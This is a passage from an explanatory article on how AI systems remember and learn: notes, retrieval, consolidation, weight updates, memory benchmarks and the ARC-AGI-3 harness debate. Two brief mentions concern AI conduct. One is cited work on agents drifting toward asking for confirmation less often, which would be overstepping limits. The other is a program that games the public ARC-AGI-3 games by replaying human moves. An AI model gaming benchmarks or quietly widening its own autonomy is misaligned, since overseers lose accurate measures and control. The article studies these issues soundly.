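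The note may also have dropped out of use by then. Vaughan reports that Codex by default stops using notes that have gone unused for 30 days, and the deadline has gone unused for 35. This does no harm with an expired deadline, but it would be worse with a fact that matters once a year, such as which accountant has the tax records. Vaughan objects that the rule treats all notes alike. OpenAI tells users to keep rules that must always apply in a separate instructions file. Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco shop, needed something similar for its staff handbook.

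### Retrieval from past exchanges

Instead of deciding in advance what will matter, a system can store everything and search it later. Usually a small network converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the network converts that too, and the software ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the question's:

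$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The system adds the best few passages to the context window, so a store can hold years of conversations while each answer uses only a few hundred or a few thousand extra tokens.

The search finds passages that resemble the question, which are not always the ones that answer it. To use invented scores, the question "When is my grant report due?" might score 0.9 against "My grant report is due on Tuesday" but only 0.4 against "They've moved it to Friday", which doesn't mention a grant, a report or a due date. If the software returns only the first passage, the model will confidently answer "Tuesday" because it never receives the correction. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure with summaries, where one written months ago can override fresh evidence because it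 "retrieves more strongly". Storing neighbouring messages together would help, as would favouring recent ones, though favouring recent messages can make the search miss an old fact that is still true.

### Background consolidation

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. The model usually added to the list only when given a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, using it could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else, and the notes became outdated.

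In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls dreaming to ChatGPT, and in 2026 it made a much-improved version the basis of ChatGPT's memory. Between conversations, a model goes through the user's chat history and writes an up-to-date account of the person, without being asked to remember anything. ChatGPT can use this account in later conversations. Users can read a summary of it, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should avoid.

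The process also updates memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The deadline would similarly become something like "Her grant report was due on Friday 9 October 2026". That is nearly all of a good answer, but ChatGPT could say whether she sent the report only if she had told it.

Consolidation takes a lot of computing, because a model has to reread and rewrite stored information in the background for hundreds of millions of people, including those who never return. OpenAI says it cut the computing needed for free users about fivefold before offering them the feature. Consolidation typically fails when the model rewrites something incorrectly. If it wrongly took "They've moved it to Friday" to be about a dentist's appointment, every later conversation would start from that mistake. Ding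 and colleagues say consolidation can also lose an exact date or name that a later action needs, even when the summary does well on general tests of recall.

### Putting the fact in the weights

Developers can also train the model itself on new information in three main ways. They can retrain it on newer text every few months and release the result to everyone, train a small adapter for one customer, or let the model update its weights as it runs.

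General retraining is no use for the deadline. The report would be long overdue by the time the new model came out, and the user would not want her deadlines in a model that strangers also use. An adapter is a better fit. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large matrix of weights $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so training sets only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the number in $W$. Each customer can have a separate adapter on top of the same model.

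#### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new data. It can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model's answer is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It is then trained to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Because $x_2$ is 0, only $w_1$ affects this answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The answer for (1, 1) then changes from 2 to 4. Weights of $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would give both correct answers, but training on the new example alone never changes $w_2$.

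The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Replay works, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the stock of old examples grows as the model learns more. For cases where only a few old examples survive, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, have the model generate new inputs from them and record its own answers before training starts. They then scale down any weight change that would conflict with those answers. Across five models, this reduced forgetting more than existing methods did.

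#### Sparse memory finetuning

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by changing very few weights for each new fact. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one of the middle layers with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses that slot, and a value, a list of 1,024 numbers. For every token, the layer compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 closest slots in each of four parallel lookups, and adds up their values, counting closer matches more heavily.

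Training only the slots that a new fact uses sounds safe, but it still caused a lot of forgetting, because some slots do general work such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for slots that the new fact uses heavily and other text rarely does. They borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

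Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch of training text used slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and $n_i$ is how many of those batches used the slot. For example, a slot that accounts for 1% of the current uses but appears in 900 of the 1,000 ordinary batches scores $0.01 \times \ln(1001/901) \approx 0.001$. A slot with only 0.4% of the uses that appears in 4 ordinary batches scores $0.004 \times \ln(1001/5) \approx 0.021$, about 20 times as much. The software trains the 500 highest-scoring slots, which hold about half a million of the table's billion numbers, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

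The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions.

| Method | Fall in Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. Part of its lead came from using a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, but it forgot less even when all three methods used the same one. The larger limitations are that the model was small by 2026 standards and that the researchers had to build it with a memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removed the second limitation by adding memory layers to existing models, and again found little forgetting.

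A thousand facts is also not many for a system that is supposed to learn for years. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) studied a model that updates its own weights within fixed bounds, so that the file it came in stays the same. Each update left less room for the next. The model's estimated lifetime capacity was only about three times what it absorbed in its first task, and 90% of that capacity would be used up within twelve updates. Those bounds are unusually tight, so the figures don't carry over to sparse memory, but any fixed set of weights has some limit.

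#### Twenty facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model remembers earlier facts as it learns new ones. They taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. They trained a LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the model's weights before moving to the next. When they trained on a single repeated statement of each fact, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it correctly answered 46%.

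Putting a fact in the prompt works much better than retraining the model on it. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others, the original model got 83% right when the prompt contained the fact, while the retrained model got about 46% right without it. The two figures come from different sets of invented facts, but the gap is large. Even with varied examples, the twenty updates also lowered the model's average score on an unrelated set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%.

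Much of the forgetting was a failure to find the fact. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, it still typically kept 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the statement itself. About two-thirds of its wrong answers used a fact it had learned later. This tendency would help with the deadline, because the model would have learned "Friday" after "Tuesday", but it might also make the model answer "Friday" when the user asks what day her recycling goes out.

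Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from classification tasks. They trained models on a series of tasks, then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal results into an answer. When the original training used replay or similar protection against forgetting, this recovered 96% to 99% of the accuracy the models had lost compared with learning all the tasks together. After plain training, it recovered about three-quarters, so some of what those models had learned was actually lost.

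Skills may be easier to keep than facts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher gets a worked example in its prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's, in effect storing what the example shows in the model's weights. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of problems without an example and all of them with one, so the student could improve by matching the teacher. A single model then learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. However, when O'Neill and colleagues tried related methods on their twenty facts, the model kept at most 31%, less than with ordinary training on varied examples.

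### Engram's frequently updated models

Engram, a start-up founded in 2025, sells models that learn a customer's information in advance. Jessy Lin, the lead author of the sparse memory paper, is one of its founders. The following account comes from the company and its investors.

Engram says that ordinary models don't retain a customer's documents once the chat closes. It starts from existing models and spends its training budget on the customer's material, training each model for "the equivalent of hundreds of years". Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes the aim as a model with the knowledge of a company that an employee has after several years, and eventually a personal, continuously trained model for everyone. Kleiner Perkins says that Engram's models match or beat the leading systems with as little as 1% to 10% of the tokens. Both firms invested in Engram, which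 raised $98 million at a $600 million valuation when it had 13 employees, according to CTech's *AI startup Engram raises $98 million at $600 million valuation*.

The saving in tokens is plausible, since a model that has a contract's contents in its weights doesn't need the contract in its context window. Some of the company's technology falls between storing information in the weights and putting it in the window. Amplify Partners, another investor, quotes earlier research by one of the founders on "Cartridges", which leaves the model unchanged and trains a smaller replacement for the keys and values that a long document would produce.

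In its work with Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, Engram combines model weights with structured notes and document search, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. One possible reason is that a changed deadline would reach the weights only after the next round of training, whereas a note can be updated at once.

### Do good notes amount to learning?

Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. Ben Thompson disagreed in *Write Things Down*, an essay in his newsletter Stratechery. He defines AGI as "AI that learns continuously" and says that no current language model does. He gives the example of planning a home server in August with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Computer memory had become far more expensive since the model's training data ended in January, so Claude kept getting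 the prices wrong and advising him to wait for them to fall.

Thompson considers the best case against his view, which is that AGI arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code, because the harness wrote notes and read them back. He calls this a crude form of memory that simulates continuous learning while the model stays frozen. He doesn't think it counts, but he adds that this may not matter, since people also accumulated learning over the centuries by writing things down.

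The software developer Manton Reece (2026) replied the same day, accepting Thompson's definition but writing that memory is now so good that "it's almost indistinguishable from learning". His Codex folder holds 7 megabytes of small text files. At about four characters per token, that is about 1.75 million tokens, more than even a million-token window can hold, so Codex must be loading only some of the files at a time.

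Thompson and Reece are partly talking about different things. Thompson is describing the model, whose weights don't change, and Reece is describing the whole system, which does improve as he uses it. Both men already agree on where the improvement is stored, so deleting the folder to show this would be less useful than examining what the system does differently in use. There are at least three things to measure.

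One test is whether a fact has an effect when nobody asks about it. If the user had asked on 6 October for a long lunch on Friday, an assistant that had properly absorbed the deadline would have pointed out the clash. A system that searches its notes for "lunch" would miss it, while one that loads a complete profile every time would probably pass. Thompson's server is a harder case. A note saying that memory prices have doubled would correct the price, but the advice to wait was based on a broader view of the market, and how much one line would change that view is an open question.

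Someone could also test how a system's performance changes with practice by giving it a hundred sets of accounts to reconcile, all from different firms, and recording its mistakes and token use on each. Notes such as "check whether two invoices share a payment" should help early on. If the system keeps only notes, the gains should level off once the useful advice is in the file, and it will still use tokens to read the file. A bookkeeper who does a hundred sets keeps getting faster and no longer needs the checklist.

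The third test is whether the benefit lasts as the system stores more. Notes work best when there are few of them, because the right one gets harder to find as they pile up. A system that learns should be able to use its thousandth lesson about as easily as its tenth. Weight updates don't pass this test reliably either, as the example of the twenty facts showed.

Reece currently has the stronger argument when it comes to facts about a user. A note is quicker to write than a change to the weights, easier to correct, and more likely to produce the right answer. Thompson's doubt is harder to dismiss when it comes to skills, because much of what a practised person can do is difficult to put in a text file. In their 2007 account of AGI, Pennachin and Goertzel required a system to use earlier experience to get better at new types of problem, and a 7-megabyte folder does not by itself show that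 a system can do this.

### What research on memory neglects

Most research on agents' memory is about getting information into and out of it. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, by the stages of memory each deals with. A work could count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing it | 200 | 46% |
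| Auditing how the system used it | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back its effects | 27 | 6% |

The researchers call their counts estimates, which depend on where they looked. They searched especially hard for work on the neglected stages, so the true imbalance may well be greater than they estimated. But the imbalance is shrinking. The share of works that deal with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

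Rollback matters once an assistant acts on what it has stored. Suppose it books a courier for Tuesday morning based on a stored note. Later changing the note to "Friday" doesn't change the booking. To fix this, the system needs a record that the booking depended on the old date, and a way to cancel the booking. None of the 435 works reports how often such a recovery succeeds after stored information is found to be corrupt, or what resources it takes.

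Only 72 works deal with what Ding and colleagues call authority, meaning whether a stored item still entitles the system to act. If the user let the assistant email her funder about the extension in October, it is unclear whether the assistant may email the funder again in November. A stored password raises the same question with more at stake. Ding and colleagues also cite work on how ordinary conversations gradually make an agent less likely to ask for confirmation, even though nobody decided to give it more freedom.

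Deletion is difficult for a related reason. The user might delete the October conversation, but by then the date could also be in a note, a search index and a consolidated profile. If someone has trained the date into a model's weights, there may be no separate entry there to delete.

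## How a claim about memory is tested

A company could claim persistent memory for an assistant that remembers a user's first name for a week, or for one that gets better at the user's job over a year. The claim is testable only if the company specifies what the system keeps, for how long, through how many changes to the facts, and whether keeping it improves later work. Researchers have a test for each of these parts. The examples in this table use the grant report whose deadline moved from Tuesday to Friday.

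| What the claim must specify | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How long the system keeps information | Delayed recall | Ask who is funding the grant after 200 unrelated conversations |
| How many changes it can follow | Replacing outdated facts | Move the deadline three times, then ask when it is |
| What it keeps and what it lacks | Admitting ignorance | Ask whether she sent the report, which she never mentioned |
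| Whether later work improves | Transfer to new tasks | See whether next year's report needs fewer corrections |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. One that saves every message and searches them by similarity may have excellent recall and still answer "Tuesday". One that never answers "I don't know" can still average 90% if only 10% of the questions are unanswerable. Separate scores for each ability are therefore more useful than a single average.

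Researchers usually measure the delay in tokens, not months. This makes sense for stored text, which doesn't fade but gets harder to find as other material accumulates. But a test that takes a few hours doesn't cover changes that happen over months. For example, the developer may replace the model, or the software may stop using old notes, as Codex does by default after 30 days.

### LongMemEval-V2

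The original LongMemEval, from 2024, has 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) says that some questions concern facts that later changed, and that the system should decline to answer others because the conversations don't contain the answer. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) puts the conversation histories at about 115,000 tokens. A model with a million-token context window can now read a history of that length at once, so it could do well without any memory system.

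*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a memory system can make an agent as knowledgeable as an experienced colleague. Its histories are far longer and cover a different subject. They are records of AI agents working on customised websites, including an online shop, a forum and ServiceNow, a platform for managing office work. The smaller version has 100 records per history, or about 25 million tokens, and the larger one has about 500 records, or 115 million tokens. A question typically requires information from only one or two records.

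The 451 questions cover five abilities: recalling details of a page, tracking how actions change a site, knowing the steps of common tasks, knowing the site's recurring pitfalls, and noticing when a question assumes something false. The researchers kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong when they couldn't see the history. Agents had failed at about half of the tasks in the original pool of records, and many answers appear only in the failed attempts.

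The memory system receives the records one at a time, then a question. It passes up to 200,000 tokens of evidence to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which writes the answer. Every memory system uses the same model, so differences in score come from how well each system stores and selects evidence.

| Method | Score, 25 million tokens | Score, 115 million tokens | Seconds per question, larger version |
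|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Basic search | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| Search with added notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R: a model searches three kinds of stored entry | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26 |
| Codex, searching the records as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 186 |
| AgentRunbook-C: Codex with instructions and helper tools | 74.9% | 70.1% | 140 |

The best method averaged 72.5%. Codex's score fell about one point when the history became more than four times as long, while basic search's fell nearly five. An agent that can open a file, find nothing useful and try another seems to handle a large store better than a single search does. But the agent takes two or three minutes per question, which is too slow for conversation.

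Some of the errors have little to do with storage. In a separate trial, the researchers gave Codex only the records that contained the answers. It got 90% of questions right overall, but only 52% of those about pitfalls. Evidently, it often failed to identify what had gone wrong even when it had the right record.

The newest scores are lower. *MemoWM* (October 2026) tested twelve existing memory methods on the same benchmark with a different set-up, and they scored between 29% and 45%. Basic search scored 40%, and only one of the other eleven, MemGPT, was clearly better. The different set-up makes these scores hard to compare with the 72.5%, but they suggest that many purpose-built memory systems are little better than basic search.

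LongMemEval-V2 grades answers, but an assistant can give the right answer and still do the wrong thing. For example, it might say the report is due on Friday and then book the courier for Tuesday. *When Does Memory Help?* addresses this with a test called MERIT, in which an agent acts in a simulated world and software checks its final state. In the harder tasks, the agent has to act on the latest value of a fact that has changed.

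### When memory makes things worse

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent with outdated memories can do worse than one with none. The simulated agent chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks, and a hidden rule determines which tool works. The rule is stable for a while, so remembering past successes helps, but then the rule reverses without warning. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times, repeated the test with real files and software tools, and ran a similar one in which a user's preferences reversed. The table gives the share of tasks the agent got right during the full reversal.

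| Type of memory | Tool rule reverses | Same, with real files | User's preferences reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.837 |
| Append-only: keeps every entry in use | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| TEPA: withdraws contradicted entries | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.872 |

Without memory, the agent uses its default choices, which are right 31% of the time. With append-only memory, it follows a record of what used to work. A search by relevance keeps finding that record because it still matches the task perfectly.

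Zhou and colleagues express this as a simple condition. If the agent retrieves an outdated entry with probability $\xi$ and then follows it with probability $\eta$, memory does more harm than good when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

where $b$ is the improvement in the success rate from entries that are still correct. Suppose outdated entries turn up in 60% of tasks and the agent follows them half the time. They then cost it 30 percentage points, and if the correct entries add only 20, the agent would do better with no memory.

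Replacing old entries with new ones did not help in the tool test, where this method also scored 0.210. It saved only successes, so an agent that kept using the old tool had no new success to save. TEPA also counts failures, and once an entry has enough recent results and fewer than about a third are successes, TEPA stops retrieving it but keeps it in an archive. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came just after the reversal, before it had enough evidence.

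The researchers used a fixed program instead of a language model as the agent in the reversal tests to isolate the effect of memory, so these figures do not predict how often ChatGPT would be wrong. A language model that retrieved both "due on Tuesday" and "moved to Friday" could often work out which one was current. In a further test, a DeepSeek model correctly answered 58% of questions about facts that had changed with append-only memory, and 89% with either TEPA or simple replacement. Simple replacement seems to be enough when someone states the new fact, while TEPA's extra mechanisms help when the system has to infer the change from its own failures.

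TEPA also has limits. It needs a label for what each entry is about, which is easy to provide for a deadline but harder for a vague impression of what a client likes. It scored 4% on questions that required combining several facts. It did no better than an agent with no memory over the whole preference test, which included periods when its memories were correct.

Memory can also hurt performance by leaving something out. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) had models play Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid, and gave them a memory that omitted their earlier shots. A competent, predictable agent kept repeating its best opening and fired at only 2.8 different squares per game on average, while a weaker, more erratic agent fired at 16.5.

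### Measuring whether later work improves

A strong model may do well on the last task in a series simply because it is a strong model. To separate learning from existing skill, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system on the same problems with and without its earlier experience. Their gain measure is

$$g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

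where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible one. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has made 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, so its gain is 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar product-review database with cryptic table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. An agent that notices early that some prices are in cents and others in dollars needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

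The highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. When the same model could carry forward only its own notes, the gain was 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gave a gain of 20.1%, while an elaborate memory system called ACE gave 8.6% and cost more than three times as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems, though one of these, Mem0, matched it with GPT-5.4. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

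Keeping everything is practical here because each series has only tens of problems, but it would be impractical for an assistant used daily for years. The models are also from early 2026, and the systems near the top of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard are all of that generation. Astra might well do better.

The research group Epoch AI tests whether a model learns across repeated plays of a game. The model plays eight times to learn and twice more for a score, and its result is the better of those two scores.

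### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The best-known result about AI memory in 2026 came from a benchmark for general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition is about learning, so a system that already had every skill would qualify only if it could also acquire new ones.

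*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games built to test this. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or the aim. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that knowledge of the world is little help.

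There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The developers tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, usually for less than ten minutes, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all.

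#### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the AI takes $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that matches the baseline scores 100% on a level, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or about 47%. Each game's score is also capped, so an AI cannot make up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on others.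 The final score is the average over all games.

An AI could score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching people on most levels and failing some of the later ones, so the score isn't the percentage of games it solved.

The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so it is harder to match than the average person's score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

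The score counts only actions in the game, not the time an AI spends thinking between moves or the tokens and money it uses. This makes sense for measuring how much experience a system needs, but it covers only one kind of efficiency.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that a model could win a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false premise that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept acting on the same premise and never recovered.

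### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had access to its earlier moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

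When OpenAI switched to retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Its weights were the same in both runs, so the difference came entirely from what it could retain between moves.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the visible notes it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

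| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Rough cost, standard harness | Rough cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

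With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. The 99.9% that OpenAI quotes in its launch announcement is the best of six adapter runs. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be chance.

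Neither company published a separate score for each feature, so it is less clear which part of the adapter helped most. Astra's score rose by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when it presumably had little private reasoning to retain. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the history, probably accounts for much of that gain.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison. That is still an eightfold increase, so the model itself clearly improved.

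With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so by this measure it learned the games at least as efficiently as people. But it was far more expensive, as the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize originally refused to use special harnesses for official scores because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the engineers who had prepared it. Results from a harness built by researchers at Duke University were good evidence for this concern. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. It evidently contained a strategy that suited some games and not others.

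OpenAI's adapter is a different sort of harness because it contains no advice about the games and uses features that are also in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI argues that its models learn during training to work with retained reasoning, so a test that removes it measures them under conditions customers rarely encounter.

ARC Prize makes a better case for the standard harness for comparing companies. Every model gets the same interface, and anyone can read the notes the model carries forward, whereas even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which is reasonable because a very capable system should be able to write itself adequate notes.

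The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move and would probably have done much worse if they had. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with Claude, unless both models can use their own companies' features. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them. TNW objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9% score, while OpenAI sells a model, but acknowledges that any developer can use the adapter's features, so customers can buy essentially the same system.

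The gap between the two scores is also evidence about memory. The standard harness tests whether Astra can decide what to write down, and at maximum effort its own notes helped it much less than OpenAI's automatic record did.

Both harnesses test memory within a single game, which usually takes a person a few minutes. Astra had to remember on level 5 what it had learned on level 2, and it did so extremely well with the adapter. ARC Prize did not ask it to return to a game a month later, after hundreds of others, or after someone had changed the rules. The benchmark is also poorly suited to testing whether a system learns from one game to the next, because its designers rejected games that were too similar. They took it as a sign of too much overlap if one program could solve two games with less than half the code of two separate programs.

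ARC Prize said at the launch of the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI, and it did not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people have to learn.

### Opus 5 and the 25 public games

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%, nearly matched Astra's best result when it used an open-source harness. The harness saves every move in a log and lets the model search the log, write programs and keep notes in files.

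The claim holds up, but only for the 25 public games. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) reports that Opus 5 completed all 183 levels in the best of three runs. The other two runs scored 98.33% and 96.87% under somewhat different conditions. With a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the same basic harness never scored above 9%, so the harness did not solve the games by itself.

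The comparison with 30.16% is less sound. ARC Prize does not put public-set results on its official leaderboard, so that figure presumably comes from the semi-private games, and both the harness and the games were different. It is hard to tell which way this skews the comparison, because ARC Prize called the public games materially easier in April but calls them harder in its current testing policy.

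Public games also allow cheating that private ones don't. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. To guard against cheating, Wu, Passenger and Song used a prompt that names the available actions without explaining them, and gave the agent no access to the internet or to its files from other games. However, they took the basic design from PRO-LONG, whose developers had helped ARC Prize test the benchmark before its launch. A run on the private games would be more convincing.

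The study is most useful as a record of how an agent handles its own memory. The model starts each turn with only the log and its files, so the researchers could trace what it kept. Across seven runs with three models, the agents abandoned 74% of the programs they had written before a change of level. They usually carried over the general rules of the game by writing them out again in a new program. They never removed mistakes from their notes and only added corrections further down. This worked because the agent could check a doubtful note against the log, which preserved what had happened.

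Outdated facts still caused errors. In one game, the direction of a control reversed at level 5 and again at level 6. In all three Opus 5 runs, the agent assumed the old direction at level 5 and failed at first. In two runs, it then rewrote its program to check the direction on each level, and it got past the next reversal within a few moves. In the third run, which scored 99.95%, the agent replaced the old value with the new one without allowing for another change, so it was wrong again on level 6.

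### A model with 120 times the memory

On 3 December 2026, 0G Labs, a company that develops AI and blockchain software, released a model called 0GM-2.0. Riley (2026), in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, reports that the model can draw on up to 120 million tokens, compared with the million-token context windows of leading models. It has a built-in memory that grows during a conversation, and it determines when to search that memory.

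The company says the model can store 120 million tokens, but that figure doesn't measure how long the memory lasts. A memory that grows "as a conversation progresses" may or may not last into the next one. The comparison with context windows is also uneven, because a leading model with a search tool can already draw on far more text than fits in its window, as Codex did with the 115 million tokens of LongMemEval-V2. Any advantage of 0GM-2.0 would have to come from finding and connecting information better rather than from storing more.

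0G Labs tested this on ten benchmarks against Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and reports that 0GM-2.0 beat all three on seven. It says the largest improvement over an earlier version of the method was on MuSiQue, which requires connecting two to four separate facts. A model with only 35 billion weights that can do this would be useful. However, the company ran the tests itself, and it gave the rival models the same search set-up instead of the memory features their developers designed for them. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much such a choice can affect scores.

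The benchmarks that Riley names, including MuSiQue and the trivia test TriviaQA, use facts that stay the same throughout the test. Good scores are evidence of recall, but don't show whether 0GM-2.0 would replace Tuesday with Friday, say that it can't tell whether the user sent her report, or do a better job on next year's report. LongMemEval-V2 would test some of this, and its longest histories would just fit into the new model's memory.

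## How a claim to have reached AGI is judged

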